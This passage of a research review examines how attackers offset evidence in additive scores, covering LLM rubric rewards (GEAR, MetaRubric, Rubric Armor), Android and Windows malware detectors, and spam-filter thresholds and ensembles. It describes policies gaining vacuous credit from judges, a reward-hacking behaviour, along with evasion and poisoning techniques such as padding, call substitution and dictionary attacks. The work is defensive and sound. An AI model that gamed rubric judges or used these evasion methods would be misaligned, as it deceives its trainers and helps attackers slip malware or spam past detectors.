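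Before training, a language model reads each prompt and rubric and draws a graph of the dependencies between criteria. It marks each dependency with one of three types, and each type has a retention factor λ, the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails completely:

| Type of dependency | λ |
|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 |
| Activation (the criterion applies only if a condition holds) | 0 |

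During training, a judge estimates the probability pᵢ that an answer meets each criterion. GEAR then works through the graph, starting from the criteria that depend on nothing, and calculates an adjusted probability for each:

q̂ᵢ = pᵢ × product of [q̂ⱼ + (1 − q̂ⱼ)λⱼᵢ] over all prerequisites j of criterion i

The reward is the usual weighted sum with q̂ in place of p. Suppose the judge gives the hospital advice a probability of 0.9 but the instruction to seek emergency care only 0.3. If the instruction is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted value is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. If it is weak, the value is about 0.65. Hard gating would treat the 0.3 as a "no" and reduce the value of the hospital advice to zero.

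Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each reward, three times per setting. They used 4,500 HealthBench prompts for training and held back 500 for testing:

| Reward | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 62.5 |

The pattern was the same on a writing benchmark and a legal one. The specific dependencies seem to matter, because randomly rewired graphs lowered the Qwen model's HealthBench score to 55.8. Part of the benefit comes from making the dependencies explicit, since Lv and colleagues got a little over half of GEAR's average gain when they wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion and used an ordinary sum.

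These scores come from the benchmarks' own rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this kind of score rose even as the answers became less appropriate, so GEAR's gains don't rule out the same problem. Lv and colleagues also had people compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. The raters preferred GEAR to the sum in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers seemed to match the rubric, not whether an expert would consider them correct.

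GEAR also addresses only part of the offsetting problem, because meeting independent criteria can still make up for a critical failure. For example, GEAR discounts advice that depends on a missing emergency instruction, but a list of other warning signs may not depend on that instruction and would then keep its full value.

### Why strict gates helped in one study and hurt in the other

Strict groups did better than the sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but hard gating did worse than the sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments. The difference in what they measured can't explain this, because strict groups also raised coverage, from 32.1 to 33.8, and coverage is the measure closer to the HealthBench scores that hard gating lowered.

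A more likely explanation is how each method handles the judge's mistakes. With hard gating, the judge rates each criterion separately, and the program turns those ratings into yes-or-no gates. If the judge wrongly rejects a basic criterion, everything that depends on it loses its credit, and these losses build up along a chain. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets, a criterion with three prerequisites in a row keeps its credit only 73% of the time. In ProRubric, the judge reads the whole group and gives one verdict, so a mistake affects only that group.

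Lv and colleagues measured how much credit survived when the judge accepted both a criterion and its prerequisite. Hard gating kept only 19% of it, presumably because a prerequisite elsewhere in the graph had failed. GEAR kept only 27%. On 300 cases that people had labelled, hard gating kept 23% and GEAR kept 65%.

GEAR's average score across the three benchmarks was 66.4 with no discount, 72.6 at the standard discount strength and 68.0 at the strongest. At the strongest setting, a failed strong prerequisite leaves almost no credit, yet GEAR still did better than hard gating, which averaged 64.0. The main remaining difference is that GEAR uses the judge's probabilities, while hard gating rounds them to yes or no. This suggests that rounding caused much of hard gating's poor performance.

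Mistakes in the graph can add to the problem. Two people checked 180 of the dependencies and accepted 91.7% as valid. At that rate, roughly one of the about 11 dependencies in a HealthBench rubric would be wrong. GEAR softens the effect of a wrong prerequisite, but under hard gating such an error can remove all the credit from a good answer.

This explanation is still an inference, because the two studies used different policies, judges and training data. If it is right, a strict gate is best kept for requirements that a judge can check reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* compromises by allowing an answer to score between 0.5 and 1 on one essential criterion. The reward is zero if a second essential criterion is only partly met, or if any scores below 0.5. The paper allows no exceptions for repetition loops or answers that mix languages, which are easier to recognise.

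## Can the signals and their weights be chosen so that little can be offset?

A designer can keep the plain sum instead of adding rules about combinations, and choose its terms to resist manipulation. The designer can spread the weight so that no single addition changes the score much, allow only weights that count against an input, or pick signals that are hard to fake.

### Spreading the weight

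Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009) was an early attempt to even out a classifier's weights. Demontis and colleagues tried a method from this line of work on Drebin, the Android malware detector. They trained 50 linear classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the signals, and averaged the outputs. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Its weights are more even, probably because a classifier trained without a strong signal puts more weight on weaker ones.

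Their own method limits each weight directly. Drebin normally learns its weights with a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a weighted sum that separates malware from harmless apps with some room to spare. The secure version, Sec-SVM, solves nearly the same problem:

minimise ½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every signal k

Here f(xᵢ) is the score of training app i, with the threshold at zero, and yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app. The first term discourages large weights. The second penalises apps that score on the wrong side of zero or too close to it, and C balances the two terms. Only the limits lₖ and uₖ are new. They prevent a very informative signal from getting as much weight as it otherwise would, so the classifier has to rely more on other signals.

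Demontis and colleagues chose the weight limits by simulating attacks on validation data, then tested the detectors at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless apps. An attacker who knew every weight could cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two signals, but had to change fifteen to cut Sec-SVM's rate that far. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

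The ordinary SVM relied on some odd features. Only 0.6% of malware declared that it needed a touchscreen, yet adding that declaration was one of the attacker's most common changes against this SVM. The attacker hardly ever made that change against Sec-SVM.

The loss in accuracy was small. Without an attack, the averaged classifier detected more than 96% of malware, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. Sec-SVM also needs many signals, some of them redundant, so people can't explain its decisions by a few strong ones.

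Spreading weight evenly across the signals delays evasion but does not prevent it. After enough changes, the malware in these tests had almost the same signals as harmless apps, and Demontis and colleagues concluded that no learning method could then separate the two.

### Measuring evenness

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether evenness predicts how well a detector resists added signals. They used two measures from earlier work. For m weights, let F(k) be the share of the total that the k largest hold, ignoring signs:

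E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × [m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m)]

E₂ = average weight / largest weight

E₁ and E₂ both equal 1 when all the weights are the same size. For the uneven filter in the earlier worked example, whose favourable weights are 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, E₁ is about 0.61 and E₂ is about 0.52.

A nonlinear detector has no fixed weights, so Melis and colleagues measured how much each signal contributed to a particular app's score. One of their methods multiplies the signal's value by the slope of the score at that point. Across five learning algorithms and two collections of apps, detectors whose signals contributed more evenly were harder to evade. Contributions measured by the slope alone did not reliably predict how hard a detector was to evade, perhaps because the slope also gives importance to signals that the app doesn't have.

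The measures are useful because a designer can calculate them without running thousands of attack steps for each app, but they are only a rough guide to the number of additions needed. For one malicious app, E₂ was 26% with a nonlinear SVM and 53% with Sec-SVM, but the number of additions needed rose only from 31 to 39. Neither measure reflects the total favourable weight available.

### From feature vectors to working apps

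The attacks in these two studies changed entries in a feature vector, the list of ones and zeros that records which signals an app has. A real attacker has to change the app itself, and some altered vectors may not correspond to any working app.

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) show that altered vectors can be a misleading substitute for altered apps. They retrained three Android detection systems, some on altered vectors and others on altered apps, and then attacked them with altered apps. In one attack, the app hides the call it uses to send text messages by storing it in encoded form and decoding it when the app runs. Retraining on vectors gave much less protection against such attacks than retraining on apps, and sometimes none. The gap reached 96%.

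Berger and colleagues tested retraining rather than evenly distributed weights, and their attacks included disguise as well as offsetting. Their results therefore don't refute Sec-SVM, but they are a good reason not to assume that its fifteen changes would carry over to real apps. Feature vectors are still common in this research. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses only feature vectors, partly because they make experiments easier to control.

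Attackers can also use code from real apps to make the attack easier. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tests detectors with an attack that cuts working code out of harmless apps and inserts it into malware. One insertion can add many signals, so a defence that raises the number of signals from two to fifteen may not raise the attacker's effort by nearly as much. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) objects more generally to defences that assume small changes. Attackers can add as much code as they like to a malicious program because, unlike a doctored picture, the code doesn't have to look right to a person.

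### Evidence that counts in one direction

Demontis and colleagues chose limits that allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness. The attacker therefore tended to remove signals from the app instead of adding them. A monotone classifier is stricter, because increasing a signal can never lower the score. In a plain sum, this means no signal has a favourable weight, which is close to what SpamAssassin's developers did in version 2.60.

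*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the idea to neural networks. No layer has negative weights, and the functions between layers never decrease as their input increases, so nothing a malware author adds to a file can lower its malware score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) keeps its weights non-negative by setting any negative ones to zero after each pass through the training data.

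The restriction has to hold at every step from the input to the score. *Mal2GCN* reports that a supposedly non-negative version of MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, was not monotone because of its first layer. That layer looks up a list of numbers for each byte value, and swapping one byte for another can lower some of those numbers even if none is negative.

Monotone scores also suit detectors that monitor a program while it runs. The log of the program's actions only gets longer, so in the model from *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), harmless activity after an alarm can't cancel the alarm.

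Gimenez and colleagues set out when such a guarantee holds. They call a detector robust if none of the changes available to the attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. A detector is robust if it meets two conditions:

1. The attacker's changes can only increase the signals or leave them as they are.
2. The classifier is monotone in those signals.

The first condition is easy to overlook. Adding text can only raise a count of suspicious strings, but adding other bytes lowers the proportion of a particular byte in a file, which makes histograms fragile.

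Substitution violates the condition too. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx, one count falls by one and the other rises by one, so a signal that adds the two counts doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues' system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks, so it can protect only against the kinds of change those examples contain.

They also argue the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one once its signals are suitably transformed. Strictly, the equivalence applies to the verdict and not to the score. With a threshold of 5, a detector is still robust if additions can lower a score from 9 to 6 but no further.

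### What a one-way score gives up

Evidence that lowers a message's spam score is sometimes correct. The collector from the previous section, who writes "Dear Friend" and asks about replica watches, scores 6.352 points on those two tests, but the word filter may classify the letter as ordinary correspondence and subtract 1.9, which brings it under the 5.0 threshold. A one-way filter cannot subtract points. Its operator can raise the threshold or reduce the weights instead, but either change also lets more spam through.

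Length causes a similar problem. If every term is zero or positive, the small amounts in a long legitimate message can add up to the threshold. Dividing the total by the length would fix this, but the spammer could then lower the score again by adding harmless text.

The loss of accuracy can be considerable. Incer and colleagues (2018) built a monotone malware detector and, according to Herzog and colleagues, reported that its detection rate fell by about 13%, which they regarded as a trade-off for security. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) also tries softer restrictions to recover the accuracy that strict ones lose.

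Herzog and colleagues think that this drawback is largely avoidable. Most Android detectors recognise only a fixed list of signals from their training data. In the dataset Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct signals in the test period did not appear in the training year. Their detector, MalSets, uses a general text encoder to turn each signal's name into a list of numbers, so it can also use new signals. For each position in the list, it keeps the largest value among the app's signals, and a monotone network turns these maxima into a score. If one signal has a value of 0.9 in some position and the attacker adds two signals with −0.4 and −0.6, a sum would fall to −0.1, but the maximum stays at 0.9.

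The tests of MalSets covered 30 months of apps and five families of attack. Some attackers saw only the detector's output, while others knew its design and weights and had adapted to them. None got malware past MalSets by adding code, and under attack it had the best F1 score, a measure that combines missed malware with false alarms. Since MalSets is designed so that no addition can lower an app's score, the more informative result is that it also matched the best detectors when there was no attack. Its ability to read new signals probably explains part of that result.

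The guarantee covers only additions to malware that MalSets would have flagged without them. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal or disguise.

One-way scoring doesn't transfer directly to rewards. A policy is trained to get a high score, so the equivalent rule would be that adding text never raises the reward. No response could then score higher than an empty one. A reward has to give credit for content, so the content it credits should be hard to fake.

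### Signals that are hard to fake

Favourable evidence that the adversary can't produce, such as a place on Habeas's list of users, does little harm. Demontis and colleagues suggest allowing larger weights for signals that are harder to manipulate, but they doubt that designers can easily identify those signals.

They also trained a version of Sec-SVM using only the app's manifest, which lists its permissions and components, because attackers can't easily remove anything from the manifest. Even without an attack, this version detected significantly less malware than the others.

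For Windows programs, Gimenez and colleagues pick 40 signals that are difficult to change without the source code, including the number of sections in the file, the number of functions it imports and signs that someone has removed its digital signature. They don't expect these signals to be enough alone, because an attacker can alter almost any signal to some extent by padding the program. Most of the signals are hard to reduce but easy to increase, so they combine the signals with a monotone classifier.

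### Repairing criteria during training

In a rubric reward, a criterion is easy to fake if the judge gives credit for vague text. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

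To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete either the content that a criterion required or some generic statements that it did not require, and then asked the judges again:

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
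| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the retained credit may be legitimate if GPT-5.5 didn't delete everything relevant. Even so, the required content made surprisingly little difference to the verdicts.

MetaRubric has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required information or action is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfying a criterion but 0 for including the required information or action, the answer scores 0 on that criterion.

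On most of the tasks, a second model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case from the policy's answer alone. Fan and Yoon discard any question the model can answer without seeing the policy's answer. Generic reassurance is unlikely to help with the remaining questions, so this part of the reward is harder to fake.

MetaRubric also changes the rubric between stages of training. It raises the weight of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that stop optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. It also rewrites unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A new wording has to make the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference models on held-out answers, and a separate review checks that the requirement hasn't changed. In one run, MetaRubric revised 45% of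 the HealthBench criteria.

Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with other training algorithms, including a variant called Dr. GRPO. PubMedQA asks medical research questions with a known answer of yes, no or maybe, so a policy can't raise its score there by padding. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench, and Fan and Yoon report its accuracy score:

| Test and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
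|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| PubMedQA, Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Gemma-e2b | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric clearly improves on GRPO, but changing the training algorithm without repairing the rubric achieved most of the same improvement. MetaRubric leads Dr. GRPO by less than two points in every comparison, and each result comes from a single training run.

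Two further tests on the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that the timing of the repairs matters. When Fan and Yoon kept the evidence checks but froze the criteria and weights, the HealthBench-Hard score fell by 3.2 points, to below that of ordinary GRPO. When they trained a new policy on the fully repaired rubric, it scored only 9.0, also below GRPO with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the repairs work because they follow the policy's mistakes as these change. If so, developers can't repair a rubric once and expect it to work as well for the next policy.

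### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for faulty criteria before training begins. A language model acting as the attacker writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the rubric didn't check for. If a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious, another model repairs the rubric. The repair is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

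Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics preferred the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the improvement over the one-go rubrics depended on the attacker writing deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

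They then trained three small models with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The other two were win rates not adjusted for length or style, and RubricArmor was best in both once the benchmark adjusted for them. This suggests that its policies relied less on padding, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. The attacker is also a prompted model that gets a few rounds per rubric, while a policy in training produces many thousands of answers and may find faults the attacker missed.

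The repaired criteria still go into an average with equal weights. On one benchmark, the rubrics had about 4.7 criteria each after repair, so an answer that fails only the repaired criterion would still earn nearly 80% of the reward.

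## What does moving the threshold achieve?

An operator can change the threshold without changing the signals or weights. Lowering it by d points adds d to the margin of every flagged message, whatever signals it contains. The sender then needs favourable signals worth d more points to avoid being flagged.

In the earlier worked example, a filter flags mail that scores 5.0 or more. A spam message scores 7.0, and its sender can subtract at most 2.5 points by padding it, which lowers the score to 4.5. The operator can catch the padded message by lowering the threshold to 4.5, but the filter then also flags legitimate mail that scores from 4.5 up to 5.0.

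With a threshold of 4.5, the filter still catches a message after the full offset only if the message started at 7.0 or more. A message that started at 6.0 can drop to 3.5. To keep catching everything it flagged before, the filter would need a threshold of 2.5. Smaller reductions in the threshold mostly add a little work for the sender. At 4.75, the sender needs four signals instead of three in the version with uneven weights, and ten instead of nine in the version with even weights.

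### The price in legitimate mail

SpamAssassin's developers measured this trade on stored mail, and jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008) gives the results for a setup with network lookups and a trained word filter:

| Threshold | Share of legitimate mail flagged | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.06% | 1.49% |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% |
| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
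| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% |

Lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 4.5 blocks about two thirds more legitimate messages and reduces missed spam by about a quarter. But the spam in these tests came from senders who had not reacted to the lower threshold. Once they add another half point of padding, much of the reduction in missed spam disappears, while the extra false positives remain.

The same threshold can also give very different error rates in another setup. SpamAssassin 4.0.2 comes with a file of test results, *stats-set1*, for a setup with network lookups but no word filter. At a threshold of 5.0, that setup flagged 2.8% of legitimate mail and missed 13.9% of spam.

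SpamAssassin's manual calls a threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests raising it to 8.0 or 10.0 for a large internet provider. The example message would get past either of those thresholds without any padding. Most spam would still be caught, because 88% of it scored above 10 in the tests that jmason.ie describes. Those messages would stay above 5.0 even after losing 2.5 points, so lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 4.5 makes no difference for most spam.

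### When attacks are rare

The value of a lower threshold depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Suppose a filter with the 2008 error rates handles a million messages a day, and its operator lowers the threshold from 5.0 to 4.5:

| Change per day | Half the messages are spam | 100 messages are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spam caught | 1,800 | 0.36 |
| Extra legitimate messages flagged | 200 | 400 |

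When half the mail is spam, moving the threshold to flag more messages catches nine more spam messages for each extra false positive. When only 100 messages in a million are spam, the same change adds about 1,100 false positives for each extra spam message caught, and the share of flagged messages that are spam falls from 14% to 9%.

These figures assume that the rare attackers write ordinary spam. If all 100 had padded their messages to score between 4.5 and 5.0, the lower threshold would catch them all, with four false positives for each attacker caught. That might be acceptable if the attack were serious, but only until the attackers adjusted their padding.

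In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson makes a similar calculation for a small computer network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 adds one false alarm a day, so only two thirds of alarms are genuine. A rate of 1 in 1,000 adds 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are genuine.

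Missing some intrusions has much less effect on the share of alarms that are genuine. At the lower false positive rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces that share only from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson also cites research on operators of power stations and other plants suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A threshold low enough to catch padded attacks may therefore produce alarms that nobody investigates.

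### Thresholds that follow the scores

An operator could also recalculate the threshold whenever the scores drift. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), but against corrupted training data rather than offsetting. Their attacker changes the weights the filter learns so that it blocks legitimate mail. Like offsetting, this moves scores towards the wrong side of a threshold.

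In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient's organisation correctly labels them as spam and trains the SpamBayes filter on them. The filter then treats those words as signs of spam, which raises the spam scores of legitimate messages that use them. When the attacker used a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet and attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the text, since at 2% the attack messages contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail.

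A focused attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. In tests on 20 target messages, guessing 30% of a target's words and sending 300 attack messages was enough to change SpamBayes's verdict on 60% of the targets.

SpamBayes gives each message a score from 0 to 1. By default, it accepts messages up to 0.15, rates those above 0.9 as spam and calls the rest unsure. The dynamic threshold defence replaces these two fixed numbers. It trains a filter on half of the training mail, scores the other half and calculates, for each possible threshold t:

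g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

This is the share of messages on the wrong side of t that are spam. One version sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. If an attack raised all scores by the same amount, both thresholds would rise with them and the verdicts would not change.

With the defence, SpamBayes no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam during the dictionary attacks, and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the training mail. The attack had probably not moved all scores equally. Spam that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise, so legitimate mail can reach similar scores, and no pair of thresholds can separate messages whose scores overlap.

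Nelson and colleagues had more success with a defence that removes harmful messages before training. It trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if including it causes many more errors. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against focused attacks, because a message aimed at one future email may not increase errors on the mail available for testing.

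### Choosing the threshold at random

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can aim just below it. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, study what happens if the defender varies the threshold at random. In their game, the defender chooses a threshold and the attacker chooses how strong an attack to make. The attacker gains more from a stronger attack if the detector misses it, but is penalized if the detector catches it. The defender loses from both missed attacks and false alarms.

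Their running example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. Suppose the detector can allow either 10 or 4 guesses a second, the attacker gains one point for each guess per second, and getting caught costs 2 points. If the limit is always 10, the attacker makes 10 guesses a second and is safe. If the defender uses the limit of 4 with probability q, the attacker's expected gain from making 10 guesses a second is

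10 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 10 − 12q

Making 4 guesses a second always earns 4 points, so the attacker does better with the slower attack once q is above 0.5. The defender mixes thresholds because using the strict limit only slightly more than half the time is enough to slow the attack all the time, and it avoids many of the false alarms that a permanent limit of 4 would cause.

A larger penalty for getting caught lets the defender use the strict limit less often. In the same example, the defender needs the strict limit more than 60% of the time if there is no penalty, and more than 30% of the time if the penalty is 10 points.

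Lisý and colleagues calculated the best strategies for a set of detectors from a real intrusion detection system. When the attacker knows the probabilities with which the defender picks each threshold, randomizing reduced the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. When both sides choose at the same time, the average reduction was 9%. These figures come from solving a model, not from live attacks, and they assume as many strategic attackers as ordinary ones. About 13.5% of the time, one strategy used a threshold with a false positive rate of almost 80%, which would be hard to justify where attacks are rare.

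The attacker in the game also gets only one attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a randomised detector catches the input with probability p on each independent attempt, it catches all N attempts with probability p^N. A detector that catches a strong attack 60% of the time has about a 92% chance of missing at least one of five attempts.

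Lucas and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise every time. As the attacker resubmitted images, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one at every number of copies tested. The same arithmetic applies to a threshold that the defender redraws for each attempt.

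Random thresholds therefore suit a service that can penalize failed attempts, for example by blocking the attacker's address. They do little against a spammer with many disposable accounts. If the service keeps each random threshold for longer, simply resending a message no longer helps the spammer, but the spammer has more time to locate the threshold with test messages. Lowd and Meek note that inconsistent verdicts near the threshold may even help with that search.

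### A middle band for uncertain cases

An operator can use two thresholds and send inputs that score between them to a slower check. Rspamd, another spam filter that adds up points, has several such thresholds. With its standard configuration file, *actions.conf*, Rspamd rejects messages from 15 points, marks them as spam from 6 and temporarily refuses them from 4. The sending server can try again later, and the default delay in Rspamd's documentation is five minutes.

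Adding a band from 4.0 to 5.0 to the worked example would catch the padded message at 4.5, because its sender can't get it below 4.0. Legitimate mail in the same range would arrive late instead of being blocked. But a short delay stops only senders who don't retry. A spammer who retries gets through unless the slower check uses evidence unaffected by the padding, such as a person reading the message or a new report about the linked shop.

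Reviewers also have to check the messages in the band, and the base rate of spam determines how many of those checks find any. With the 2008 error rates, a band from 3.0 to 5.0 would contain 1.23% of spam and 0.37% of legitimate mail. If half the mail is spam, about three in four of the messages reviewers check are spam. If only 100 of a million daily messages are spam, reviewers get about 3,700 legitimate messages a day and about one spam message.

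Moving the threshold can fail by leaving too many messages rated unsure. With dynamic thresholds, SpamBayes rated almost all spam unsure, so users had to sort it themselves. Nelson and colleagues consider too many unsure messages almost as troublesome as outright errors.

Operators can also separate messages just above the threshold from those far above it, which makes false positives easier to find. The developer behind jmason.ie sent messages scoring 10 or more to one folder and those scoring from 5 up to 10 to another. Few legitimate messages score above 10, so someone looking for lost mail can concentrate on the second folder, which holds much less spam.

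### Why a reward has no threshold to move

A policy in training gets credit for every extra point, so there is no passing score. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't make training stricter either. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, and the subtraction lowers both equally.

Developers can instead set a pass mark for each criterion. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to an answer that names the right drug but omits the required dose. The answer earns the criterion's points if the pass mark is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. The higher mark gives less credit for partial answers, but it also fails some good answers that the judge underrates. Even with a perfect pass mark, the points are still added together, so an answer can make up for failing one criterion by passing others.

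Early stopping instead limits the damage by ending training before the policy has exploited the reward for long. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the training reward was still rising when the HealthBench score began to fall, so developers need a separate measure to know when to stop. They may also have very little time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, more than half of the drop in appropriateness under the weighted sum came within the first 50 steps.

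## Do ensembles make offsetting harder?

An ensemble combines the scores that several models give the same input. If those scores are additive, averaging them gives another weighted sum, as with the averaged malware classifier, so the offset condition applies to the ensemble as it would to a single filter. This limits the usual argument for ensembles, which is that an adversary has to fool several models instead of one.

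Suppose two filters flag mail at 5.0 or more, and both score a spam message at 7.0. The sender can add four favourable signals:

| Signal | First filter | Second filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.75 |
| Total | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The sender needs three signals to get past either filter alone, but all four to get past the averaged filter, because the three strongest lower the score only to 5.0. Averaging spreads the weight more evenly, but the sender can still subtract 2.5 points and get through. If both filters had the same weights, averaging would change nothing.

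Averaging can also help when the members make different mistakes. If one filter subtracts 2.4 points for a signal and the other gives it no weight, adding that signal gets the message past the first filter but lowers the average only to 5.8. The second filter alone would have done better, but an operator usually doesn't know in advance which filter is right.

### Averaging, voting and taking the most severe member

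An operator can also take a majority vote, or go by the most severe member and flag a message if any filter flags it. Suppose three filters all score a message at 7.0, and each has one favourable signal that the other two ignore. The number of signals the sender has to add depends on how many points each one subtracts in its own filter:

| Rule | Signals worth 2.4 points | Signals worth 6.6 points |
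|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 |
| Most severe member | 3 | 3 |

Averaging works well only when the mistakes are small. Averaging three filters reduces one filter's error of 6.6 to 2.2, which is still more than the margin, so that one mistake is enough to get the message through. In a majority vote, each filter has one vote, however wrong its score is.

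Flagging a message whenever any filter in the ensemble flags it makes evasion hardest but also produces the most false positives. If each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail and their mistakes are independent, at least one filter flags about 3% of it, while a majority flags only about 0.03%. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise the filters' thresholds, which reduces the margins a spammer must offset. If the filters all make the same mistakes, every way of combining them wrongly flags 1%, but spam that gets past one filter also gets past the others.

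### Random subsets of signals

*Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) tested whether ensembles can protect linear spam filters by evening out their weights. It compared two ways of training the members. In the random subspace method, each member uses a random subset of the signals. In bagging, each member uses all the signals but trains on a random sample of the messages. The finished filter uses the average of the members' weights, so it runs as fast as a single filter.

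The experiments used word-based spam filters that each combined 5, 10 or 20 classifiers. The simulated spammer could add favourable words and disguise incriminating ones, starting with those with the largest weights. Bagging always made the filters harder to evade. Random subsets helped logistic regression slightly when there were more than five classifiers, but didn't help support vector machines against a spammer who knew the weights.

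The spammer's knowledge seems to have mattered more than the ensemble. Detection was measured on a scale from 0 to 0.1, covering false positive rates of up to 10%. For logistic regression, with or without an ensemble, detection fell to 0.08 after fewer than 20 word changes when the spammer knew the weights. The same drop took more than 60 changes when the spammer's ranking of the words was partly wrong, and more than 400 when the ranking was random. A spammer who knew the weights could get all the spam through with enough changes.

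Random subsets worked better on SpamAssassin's tests. Of the 549 tests in the experiment, the nine based on the word filter's rating are far more informative than the rest, so a learning algorithm gives them most of the weight. Some members of a random-subset ensemble are trained on few or none of these nine, so they rely on other tests. The ensembles were almost always harder to evade than a single classifier, but often less accurate on unmodified mail. SpamAssassin's own weights, which its developers adjust by hand, were more even than any of the learned weights. The filter using them was also harder to evade than the single classifiers, but less accurate.

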